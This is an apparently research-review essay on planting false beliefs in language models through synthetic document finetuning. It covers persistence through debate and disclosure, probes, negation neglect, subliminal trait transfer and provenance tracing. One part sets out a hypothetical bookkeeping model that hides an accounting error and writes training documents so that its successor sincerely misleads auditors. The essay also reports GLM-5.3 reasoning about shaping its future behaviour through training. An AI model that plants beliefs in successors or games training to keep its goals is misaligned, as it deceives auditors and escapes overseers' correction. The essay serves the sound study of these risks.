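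Slocum and colleagues found that more reasoning did not consistently weaken planted beliefs. They planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They asked it to think in up to 30 steps, to analyse the question more rigorously, or to imagine that it had a full working day, and they also forced it to use a fixed number of tokens. In every condition they told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable. The model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. In one case it noted that people commonly recommend 350°F for cakes but still settled on 450°F. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model had begun to repeat itself. They suspect that current training gives models little practice at questioning facts they firmly believe.

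### What probes could still tell apart

The researchers also trained a probe on the models' internal representations of ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the planted claims. It mostly classified the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except when the claims were egregious. But it did so for prompted models as well as finetuned ones, so it couldn't distinguish beliefs that would survive a debate from those that wouldn't.

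A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in it and added 20 claims they hadn't planted. To test each claim, they trained a probe on the other 59 to separate true from false. The probe identified most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. This suggests that the model represented the falsehoods the probe missed much as it represented real knowledge.

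The planted true claims were a check that the probe wasn't just detecting machine-written material. But a successful probe doesn't prove that the model secretly disbelieved a claim. The false documents used words such as "surprising" more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have partly detected how normal a statement sounded. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes how researchers who have both versions of a model can also find traces of finetuning by comparing activations before and after it. The finetuned model can't make this comparison itself because it has no copy of its earlier version.

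Conversely, a model can behave as if it believes something it doesn't. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that researchers can't assume a model believes whatever they finetuned it on, because it may be playing a role or may hold the belief only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against role-play. When they told a model that hadn't been finetuned on a false claim to pretend the claim was true, it did well on simple questions but dropped the claim when told to examine its own reasoning. Finetuned models mostly kept the claim when given the same instruction to examine their reasoning.

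It is harder to rule out that a planted belief is tied to particular contexts. The evaluation group Apollo Research found that some finetuned models could state a planted fact when asked but ignored it in tasks where it mattered. Its *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026) recommends making the training documents resemble the later task. This failure doesn't show that the model disbelieves the fact, since a person may also know the rule for a tricky verb and still get it wrong in conversation. But a planted belief may affect the model in fewer situations than an interview with it suggests.

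### Telling the model that something it learned is false

In their most direct test of disclosure, Slocum and colleagues put an instruction before a question about the planted claim. The instruction began "You were just finetuned on something false" and told the model to answer from common sense and first principles, according to what it actually believed. Belief fell substantially in the prompted models but only slightly in the finetuned ones.

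This looks like evidence against the prediction. Suppose a model is 95 percent confident that cakes bake at 450°F. It believes the notice and thinks there is an even chance that the false thing was about cakes. If it was, the claim is false, and if it wasn't, the model's confidence can stay at 95 percent. Overall, its confidence should be

$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.475$$

A model that reasoned this way would no longer believe the claim by Mele's standard of confidence above 0.5.

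But the notice doesn't identify the false claim, and a model has far more beliefs than Ike's diary has entries. It might give the cake claim a negligible chance of being the false one, though it should give a higher one when the notice comes just before a question about cakes. The model is also told to give its actual belief, and if the finetuning worked, that *is* 450°F. If someone told Ike that he had recently read something false and asked what he really thought about that day's class, he would probably say that he was brilliant, unless he suspected the diary. The instruction is a good way to expose hidden disbelief, as it did in the prompted models, but a weaker test of what happens when a believer learns where a belief came from.

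A model could do more with the notice if it could work out which belief was meant. Slocum and colleagues told models that finetuning had recently taught them some false information and asked what it was. Models trained only on the synthetic documents sometimes named the planted claim, but they named it about as often when told that the information was *true*. Finetuning had made the subject prominent, so it came up whenever someone asked about recent training. That prominence gave the models no sign that the claim had been planted.

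The tag and the web pages removed most of even this ability. One model had learned a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When asked what false information it had learned, it said any was hard to pinpoint, then listed areas where mistakes were common, with Relyvrio as an example. A second model, which also didn't know the planted claim, could help a finetuned model identify the claim by questioning that model over several turns. Asking whether the model had any surprising beliefs also helped, because the documents had often described the claim as surprising.

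Models didn't believe planted claims any less when they were told how developers plant beliefs, whether before or after the planting. The researchers used a post from Anthropic's research blog that describes synthetic document finetuning, and removed its references to the claims they were testing. They trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of the post before planting the claims. They also showed the post itself to models that already held planted beliefs.

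Full disclosure would mean telling a model which belief someone planted, who did it and how, and giving it good reason to accept this. Models in the debates were told that their claims were false, but not that anyone had planted them. The blog post described the method without naming the claims. So these results show that planted beliefs can survive general warnings and opposing arguments, but they don't show what a model would do if it knew as much about the origin of its belief as Ike's friend could tell him about his.

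### Documents that say they are false

Developers can also disclose the origin in the training documents. Slocum and colleagues began each document with a notice that it was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make language models believe something false. A longer version specified which parts were false, and another labelled the document a fake from "Makebelievistan". These notices weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. Yet when shown the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, the models easily noticed the disclaimer and recognised that the contents were false.

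Harry Mayne and colleagues (2026) found the same effect with even stronger warnings and called it *negation neglect*. In one example, each document says that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, but begins and ends with an emphatic statement that none of this happened. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, tested the effect and a remedy in Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. The table gives the percentage of answers that treated the planted material as false. The dentist is an invented person in Portland, and the last two columns average over 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented things.

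| How the model trained | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents marked false | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Goggles: "this is fictional" | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles: "planted in a safety test" | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |

The warnings had almost no effect. In the dentist case, the model trained on documents marked with warnings did worse than the one trained without them, though the figure for the model trained without warnings is uncertain by 20 points either way. Penman reports a similar effect for behaviour from Mayne and colleagues, who found that a model finetuned on examples of misconduct labelled as forbidden adopted the misconduct nearly as often as one trained on the same examples without labels.

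The paradox concerns what someone knows at the time she believes. When a user asks one of these models who won the race, the warning is no longer in its context, so the model need not be believing a source it knows to be worthless. Training on a marked document makes the model better at predicting both the warning and the story, but doesn't require it to connect them when it later answers a question about the story. The sleeper effect in people is similar, except that people take days or weeks to separate a message from their reason for distrusting it, while the model may never have connected the two. Negation neglect is therefore a way of meeting the forgetting condition, and it is surprising because the inducer can state the whole plan in the training text and still succeed.

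The result depends on what training teaches the model. In another version, Slocum and colleagues finetuned a model on chats instead of documents. At the top of each chat, they told the model that the facts below were false and that it must pretend they were true. When they removed this instruction, the model didn't believe the claims. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction was less effective at preventing belief when placed at the top of documents.

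Penman's remedy, Goggles, is a small additional network used only during training. A copy of the model first answers questions with a statement in its context that the planted material is fictional. The Goggles network then learns to adjust the gradient so that a model finetuned on the documents alone will give similar answers. It can then do this for documents it has never processed, which carry no warning. For the last row of the table, the statement was instead that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted the documents to test whether a model would absorb false claims.

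That version produces models that can state both the claim and its origin. On questions about the dentist, the model named Redwood in 79 percent of the answers in which it rejected the claim. On a more varied set of questions about Sheeran, it did so in 10 percent, mostly when asked whether the story was real. It never mentioned Redwood when answering neutral questions. These models could usually identify the source of the material and disbelieved it, as the paradox predicts.

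This support is limited, though. Penman trained the models to produce the rejections as well as the attributions, so knowing the origin may not be why they reject the claims. The statement also calls the claims fabrications, which makes it a rebutting defeater as well as an undercutting one. A cleaner test would teach a model that its planted claims had been chosen without checking whether they were true, and then measure whether its confidence in them returned to its level before training.

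### A worthless source in plain view

A model is most likely to connect a claim with its source when both are in its context. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* put false facts in a marked section of the prompt. In one test with 80 such facts, an untrained Qwen3-8B went along with the fact in 30 percent of its answers, but only 8 percent of its answers did so without naming the prompt as the source. The model usually treated the fact as something it had just read rather than something it knew.

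The researchers finetuned the model on documents about 10,000 false facts, with each fact displayed in the prompt. When they then put a new false fact in the prompt and asked simple questions about it, the model answered as if the fact were true, without mentioning the prompt, 86 percent of the time, up from 9 percent before finetuning. They also used a tool that translates activations from the middle of the network into words. False facts in the prompt brought up words such as "false" and "wrong" before finetuning, but afterward they did so no more than true facts.

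A model can have the source of a claim in its prompt and still treat the claim as knowledge, at least until someone argues with it. Winters's principle allows this because the prompt presents the claim as a fact, with no indication that anyone made it up. Seeing the prompt therefore undermines the claim no more than remembering that you read it in an encyclopedia would.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports a result that fits the prediction less well. Two models, Gemma and Qwen, each answered 200 multiple-choice questions with four options. Before answering, they read which option a predictor had chosen and how often the predictor was right. A predictor that is right 25 percent of the time does no better than chance, so its choice should make no difference. If it is right 0 percent of the time, the option it chose must be wrong. In both cases, both models moved substantially towards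 the predicted option. They also moved further when the stated accuracy was 1 percent than when it was 5 percent, even though 1 percent accuracy is stronger evidence against that option.

The models had all the information they needed to dismiss the prediction, but it still influenced them. Part of that influence may come from the option merely appearing in the prompt, and a changed test answer is not the same as a lasting belief. Still, the dynamic paradox assumes that someone who knows a trick is worthless will not fall for it, and these models were at least partly affected by one. Williams's claim, however, was about a believer who considers the belief and its origin together "in full consciousness", and a model with both in its context may not connect them in that way.

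### Describing learned behaviour

Models can learn some things about their own training without being told. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned models to behave in certain ways, using no training text that described the behaviour, and found that the models could then describe it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They trained models to prefer gambles to safe rewards, to write insecure code, and to get users to say a certain word without saying it themselves.

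After ordinary finetuning, the models' answers about themselves fitted the training 100 percent of the time for gambling and 82 percent for insecure code. For the word game, they fitted it 72 percent of the time when the word was "ring" and 68 percent when it was "spring". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) summarises related work in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give particular weights to the features of a choice. The models could report those weights fairly accurately without observing any of their own decisions.

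A model that can say it likes risk has learned something about itself, but not how it came to be that way. One of the gambling questions stated that developers had finetuned the model to choose in a particular way and asked which way. The question already gave the origin, so the model only had to name the behaviour. Bozoukov and colleagues also produced nearly the same self-descriptions by adding one fixed pattern to a model's activations, without changing its weights. This suggests that whatever pushes the model towards risky options may also push it towards the word "risk" when someone asks about its preferences.

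The same ability would not expose a planted belief about cakes. If asked what baking temperature it believes is right, the model will accurately report that it believes 450°F is. To expose the belief as planted, it would need to notice that this belief differs from its others, but in experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models named the planted claim about equally often whether they were looking for a true claim or a false one.

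### Noticing something put there by someone else

Lindsey tested whether Claude models could notice interference with their own processing. For a concept such as dust, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about dust, then subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey added the resulting pattern to the model's activations while it answered a different question. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one.

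Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials when the pattern was injected at the right strength and at the best point in the network. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't be inferring the injection from its own answer. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

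Detection also depended on the explanation. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. The injected patterns were unrelated to the conversation, which made them much easier to detect than a planted belief is likely to be. Finetuning makes 450°F the expected answer when someone asks about cakes, so the model may have nothing unusual to detect.

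Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how a model can mistake someone else's contribution for its own. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. When Lindsey asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the trial but added the pattern for bread to the model's activations while it read the sentence. The model was then much more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

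Adding the pattern after the reply didn't have this effect, and neither did adding the pattern for a different word. The model seems to have used what it had been representing before the reply to judge whether the reply was its own, and Lindsey had altered those representations.

If models judge other answers the same way, a planted belief should pass the test easily. Finetuning changes the weights from which a model computes its activations, so the model will already represent 450°F before it answers, and its answer will match. Nobody has run Lindsey's test on beliefs planted by finetuning, and what a model says it meant to write is not the same as where it got a belief. But the experiment suggests that a model can't rule out that a belief was planted just because it recognises the answer as its own. Ike has the same problem when he recognises his own handwriting in the diary.

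### Reciting the text that shaped it

In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss recovered part of the text that had shaped a model. In an account quoted by Willison (2025), Weiss writes that he was used to Claude models inventing parts of their system message, the developer's instructions at the start of the context. But Claude Opus 4.5 kept including a section called "soul_overview". He regenerated the response ten times and got the same text except for one missing parenthetical remark, so he doubted that the model was making it up. According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*, he went on to recover a long text about the model's character, ethics and view of itself.

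Futurism's *Funk Soul AI Models* reports that Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" on which the company had trained Claude. Anthropic published the full document in January 2026 as Claude's constitution. It is more than 35,000 tokens long, according to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026).

Documents that plant a false belief usually hide that purpose. Anthropic's guidelines describe what it wants Claude to be like, so by learning them the model also learned something about its developers' intentions. This is the clearest example of a model accessing information about how it was shaped from its weights alone. However, the guidelines mainly concern character and don't plant a false claim about the world.

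Even here the model got the source wrong, presenting text from its training as part of its system message. The consistency of the ten responses suggested that the model had memorised something, but only Anthropic's confirmation established what it was. Reciting a planted article would reveal even less about the belief's origin, because the model would repeat a claim about ovens without mentioning who wanted it to believe that.

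### How reliably models meet the stronger condition

The stronger condition rules out both remembering the origin and inferring it. Models generally meet the memory requirement because the traces of training left in their weights are too coarse to identify a planted claim. They can meet it even when the training documents openly describe the deception. They fail it when developers train them in a way that connects a claim to its origin, as Penman did. Claude partly failed it when it recited its guidelines, since it recovered the text but gave the wrong source.

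The models meet the requirement about inference less securely. Slocum and colleagues gave models the equivalent of Ike's reputation as a prankster 40,000 times, and the models met the requirement only because they never applied it to their own beliefs. The training documents often contain clues to their origin. They describe their own claims as surprising, and Apollo Research once found that a single invented name, Sarah Chen, occurred 439,000 times in its synthetic data. Before finetuning, a Llama model rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written when asked, yet it still came to believe them afterwards.

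It isn't clear whether more capable models will make the connection. Across several families of models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models believed planted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones, and within the GPT-4.1 family the largest model believed them most. But *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* points out that stronger models also introspect better and are better able to notice a conflict with what they know. The models in all these experiments are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and developers may yet train models to question their own beliefs.

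For now, whether a model keeps a planted belief depends more on the kind of claim than on the kind of disclosure. A model will probably keep believing a false story about an obscure drug approval through general warnings, debate and long reflection. But it may reject a false law of gravity even without suspecting that the belief was planted, because the law conflicts with the physics it knows.

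## What the missing memory implies for deception and honesty

A model that has learned from false articles that cakes bake at 450°F has no memory of anyone planting the idea, which removes the obstacle that the dynamic paradox describes. But that isn't enough to make the model a self-deceiver, because someone who deceives themselves on purpose must also intend to produce the false belief they end up with. Ike's friends had no memory of his forgery either, but they didn't deceive themselves, because the intention was Ike's.

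### Who did the planting

When Slocum and colleagues planted the cake belief, one party deceived another. The model had no part in the plan.

The case would be less clear if developers asked a model to write the false articles and then trained the same model on them. The model might have the whole plan in its context while writing, but the plan would still be the developers'. If a friend dictates a false diary entry to Ike and waits for him to forget the dictation, the friend has deceived Ike, even though the entry is in Ike's handwriting. The case would be different if the model also wanted to end up with the false belief.

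Models also influence their successors without meaning to. If a model sincerely believes that 450°F is the right oven temperature, and its recipes end up on web pages that developers use to train the next version, the new model inherits the mistake. Nobody has deceived it, except in the weak sense in which Mele deceived his son about the keys. Behaviour may carry over in the same way. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers aim for in current models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones, even though the documents that set those aims are provisional (OpenAI's covers only the next zero to three months).

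The only case that might count as self-deception is one where an earlier model intends its successor to believe something the earlier model thinks is false. Suppose a model that keeps a company's accounts has hidden an error in them. It expects its successor to take over the job and auditors to question the successor. When developers ask it to write training documents for the new version, it includes several hundred that describe the accounts as clean. The successor later tells the auditors, sincerely, that nothing is wrong.

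The official who planted evidence of her innocence did much the same to her forgetful later self. The bookkeeping model certainly deceived someone, even if developers switched it off before its successor existed, just as a liar can deceive someone with a letter that arrives after his death. The remaining question is whether the model deceived itself.

### Whether the successor is the same agent

The dilemma of forgetting too little or too much is harder for the successor than for Ike, who forgot only one afternoon. The successor has no memory of anything the bookkeeping model did, unless developers supply records. If the two are the same agent, it must be because of something other than memory.

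One possibility is to identify an agent with its weights. If an agent is an exact set of weights, no model survives even one step of training. That seems too strict, since people survive constant small changes to their brains. A looser standard would allow gradual change, but whether two versions count as the same agent would then depend on how developers built the later one. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model launched in August 2026, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026), and its maker credits the improvement to post-training, the later training that builds on a base model. When two versions share a base, developers may have continued training the finished earlier version, so that the new one grew out of it as an adult grows out of a child. If they instead went back to the base and trained it afresh, the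 two versions are more like siblings, and one deceiving the other would not be self-deception.

Developers can also train two successors from one model. Each has an equally good claim to be the original, but they can't both be identical to it, because they are distinct from each other. People don't divide this way, and the ordinary idea of a self gives little guidance when something does.

Another possibility is continuity of character and aims, which many philosophers count alongside memory. Resemblance alone can't be enough, because children pick up their parents' opinions and mannerisms without becoming their parents. It would matter more if the particular motive behind the plan survived. Suppose training passes on the bookkeeping model's wish for the audit to go well, but no information about the error or the false documents. The successor would believe the accounts were clean, would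 want them to be, and might leave an odd entry unexamined for that reason. This would be closer to ordinary self-deception than Ike's case, since Ike's motive had gone by the time he read his diary. The surviving wish wouldn't expose the trick, because wanting a good audit is no evidence about the accounts.

Some people would draw the boundaries of the agent differently. If each conversation is a separate agent, the one that wrote the documents ended with its conversation, and it deceived a different agent. If the agent is the whole line of models, it is more like a ministry that outlasts its staff. If officials falsify a file and retire, and their replacements believe it, saying that the ministry deceived itself would usually just mean that some officials had deceived others. It would be literally true only if the ministry had an aim of its own that the falsifiers were carrying out.

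On most of these views, the bookkeeping model deceives another party. The case for self-deception is strongest if developers trained the new version directly from the old one and the motive survived the training. The missing memory can't settle whether the model deceives itself, because the successor lacks the memory on all of these views.

### What models are known to pass on

Nobody has reported a model doing what the bookkeeping model does. The nearest observation is in Apollo Research's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026). In transcripts of routine tests, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect later models. For example, it reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more likely in future. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in later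 situations. The researchers hadn't tried to provoke this reasoning, and the test environments mentioned neither training nor future models.

Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*. Their best guess is that it developed out of elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It worries them because a model with bad goals could use it to behave well during training, keep its goals, and pursue them afterwards. In their examples, though, GLM-5.3 seemed to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted.

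So a model can, without prompting, consider its influence on later models when it decides how to act, as the bookkeeping model would need to do. But GLM-5.3 was reasoning about future conduct, not trying to instill a belief it thought was false in a later model. When it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be, it treated the later model as itself. This doesn't prove that the two are one agent, but it suggests how a model could at least *intend* to deceive itself, if it ever planned to deceive a later model that it regarded as itself.

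Other research concerns *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model, without anyone planning it, by training on data unrelated to the trait. In the best-known example, from Cloud and colleagues, a teacher instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls.

More complicated traits can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher so that it tried to cheat in every game of a chess test, for instance by overwriting the board. Students trained only on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the same model without that training. Another teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, also trained on numbers, answered in French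 for 23.5 percent of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names.

The trait can pass through text that contradicts it. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained student models on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher model with a strong preference for a certain animal. The students' preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, and rose even when the paraphrased sentences expressed dislike of the animal.

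Researchers still dispute how robust these findings are. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect appeared only with LoRA, a method that uses less computation by training a small add-on to a model's weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. After one student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, 50.4 percent of its answers mentioned wolves when the prompt included the standard instruction used in training, but only 12.9 percent did without it. The figure before training was 8.9 percent. Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA for all their students, so their results don't answer the objection about LoRA.

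Researchers also disagree about how closely related the teacher and student models must be. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must start from the same initial weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that they need not share initial weights, training text or architecture. If the later finding is right, a student can pick up a trait from a model that is clearly not an earlier version of it. Inheriting a trait this way would then be poor evidence that the two models are one agent.

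None of these teachers was trying to pass anything on, and none of the traits was a claim the teacher thought false. The students may not even have acquired the teachers' attitudes. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with owl-loving teachers can't show whether the student came to like owls or only acquired the concept of an owl.

Nobody has shown that beliefs pass subliminally, but if they do, the effect might work against the bookkeeping model. Gisler and colleagues' student models picked up their teacher's liking for an animal even though the sentences it wrote expressed dislike. Similarly, a model that wrote documents describing the accounts as clean while believing otherwise might pass on some of its disbelief through them.

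### Sincere but wrong

A model is sincere when it repeats a belief that was planted in it, no matter who planted the belief. In the story of the accounts, the plan is meant to produce this sincerity. An auditor who suspects the successor of lying will look for a difference between what it says and what it believes, but the two are the same.

*The MASK Benchmark* tests for this difference. It puts a model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, such as writing a press statement for a client, and records what the model says about some fact. It also uses neutral questions about the fact to find out what the model believes. If the statement and the belief differ, the model has lied. The benchmark scores whether the belief is true separately, as accuracy.

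Honesty and accuracy are worth distinguishing because, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to be less honest. A test that counted only true answers could easily have made these models look more honest because they knew more.

The cost of separating them becomes clear with the cake belief:

| Model | Believes | Says | Matches its belief | Matches the facts |
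|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, answering freely | 350°F | 350°F | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary, lying | 350°F | 450°F | No | No |
| Planted belief, answering freely | 450°F | 450°F | Yes | No |
| Planted belief, lying | 450°F | 350°F | No | Yes |

A cook who follows the advice of the model with the planted belief will burn the cake, even though that model passes the honesty check. She would do better with the model in the last row, which lies to her but happens to give the right temperature.

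*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) draws the same distinction, and treats a false statement as incompetence if the system assesses it as true. That label doesn't fit a planted belief well, because the model may be reasoning well from what it learned, and the fault lies with whoever chose the documents. An honesty check examines only the final speaker, so a deceiver can pass it by getting a deceived model to make the false statement.

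*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) raises this problem using an idea from the biologist Robert Trivers, who argued that self-deception evolved because people who believe their own falsehoods don't show the signs of lying. An AI that deceived itself could report its beliefs accurately and still mislead others. The argument requires only that the AI sincerely hold the false belief, so the danger is the same whether an earlier version of the model or someone else induced it.

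A false belief may arise without an inducer. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) describes "strategic delusion". Suppose training rewards a system for saying something false, perhaps because the falsehood sells a product, but penalises it for saying anything it doesn't believe. The system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Developers who use an honesty check in training may therefore help create false beliefs that the check can't detect.

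Evans and colleagues propose checking statements against the world instead. They call an AI *honest* if it says only what it believes and *truthful* if it says only what is true. A truthfulness check catches the cake claim without anyone having to work out what the model believes, or whether it believes anything. Because no system can be right about everything, they suggest a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. The cake claim would fail this standard too, since other models of the same generation give the right temperature.

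This is a good answer to the argument that planted falsehoods are undetectable, but it works only if someone knows the truth. The planted beliefs that last best are often harder to check than a false law of gravity. The history of an obscure drug approval takes some research to verify, and the state of a company's private accounts may not appear in any public source. The auditors in that story can still catch the falsehood if they examine the accounts instead of questioning the successor.

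Evans and colleagues also warn that whoever decides what counts as true might be mistaken or come under political control. They therefore want rules that prevent egregious untruths but leave AI systems free to propose unconventional views. Such rules would miss many plausible planted claims.

### Suspecting everything

A model trying to find its own planted beliefs would have less evidence than an auditor. Not remembering where a belief came from is a clue only for someone who usually remembers, and a model can't recall learning any of its beliefs, planted or not.

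The model could respond by trusting all its beliefs a little less. Suppose it has 10,000 beliefs, is 95 percent confident of each, and learns that ten of them are planted falsehoods. It doesn't know which ten. The chance that any particular belief is planted is one in a thousand, so its confidence in each should become

$$0.95 \times 0.999 \approx 0.949$$

and all ten falsehoods survive. To bring them below 50 percent, the model would have to act as if every belief had about a 47 percent chance of being planted. It would then give up all its other beliefs too, roughly 9,500 of which are true.

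Suspicion is more useful when aimed at particular subjects. Suppose the model can work out that five of the ten falsehoods are probably among its 50 beliefs about its developer's products. Each of those 50 then has a one-in-ten chance of being planted, and the model's confidence in each should fall to about 86 percent. It would still believe them, but it would have good reason to look them up before relying on them.

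### Looking up the source

A record outside the model can do what general suspicion can't, because it can cast doubt on one belief without disturbing the rest. The most developed public tool is *OLMoTrace*, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its OLMo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, explain how it compares a model's response with the whole of its training data, which for their largest model means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens:

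1. It finds the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the training data. An index sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, so the program can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.
2. It keeps the stretches made up of the least common words, since everyone writes phrases like "on the other hand".
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how relevant they are to the conversation.

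The slow part of the search takes about four and a half seconds for an average response. If the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open a web page containing the same words and decide whether to trust it. If a model had learned the cake belief from thousands of unpublished articles, a search like this might reveal a problem that questioning the model probably wouldn't.

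Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document may not have caused the response and doesn't count as evidence for the response. The search also depends on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on programs after renaming variables and other elements. On passages longer than about 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did, because the new names broke the text into short fragments that many documents share. The same problem could arise when a model paraphrases a planted claim.

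The conclusion may also be the hardest part of a response to trace. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study an OLMo model's moral judgements. Of the words that matched training data, 86 percent were in the model's preliminary reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation, and only about 1 percent in the decision. A decision may be a word or two long, so there is little in it to match. But someone investigating a planted belief wants to know where the conclusion itself came from.

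Developers can also train a model to name the dataset behind an answer instead of a single document. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DebugLM*, gave each of five training datasets its own tag and taught two models to add the right tag to an answer whenever a special marker appeared in the prompt. The models named the right dataset for about 96 percent of test questions. Putting a dataset's tag in the prompt made the models refuse almost every question related to that dataset while still answering the others.

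A dataset tag could be enough for a planted belief, since a model that attributed its cake belief to a set of invented articles would have identified the main reason to doubt it. But the five datasets covered very different subjects, and a separate small model trained to sort answers by dataset did so correctly about 98 percent of the time. A model might therefore infer the tag from the subject of the question, which would help less in telling false articles about cakes from genuine recipes. The model also reports its sources only when someone uses the marker, so the developers control whether it has access to them.

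Any search based on content would miss subliminal learning, because the documents responsible might contain only numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a method that identifies the acquired trait from the changes training made to the student's weights, without using the training data. The method works on traits that researchers can connect with a word, such as the name of an animal, so a belief about a company's accounts would be harder to find.

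The larger difficulty is that a developer who planted a belief would also hold the evidence. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that it may be impossible to trace answers to sources when the data are proprietary. An outside auditor would need access to the training data and some assurance that the data were complete.

If an earlier model planted the belief, the developer was also deceived and has good reason to investigate. It can compare the documents that model wrote with the company's actual accounts and read the model's reasoning from the time. Højmark and Newman urge developers to look for update-aware reasoning in transcripts from training itself. Those transcripts could contain a plan like the bookkeeping model's if the model worked it out in words.
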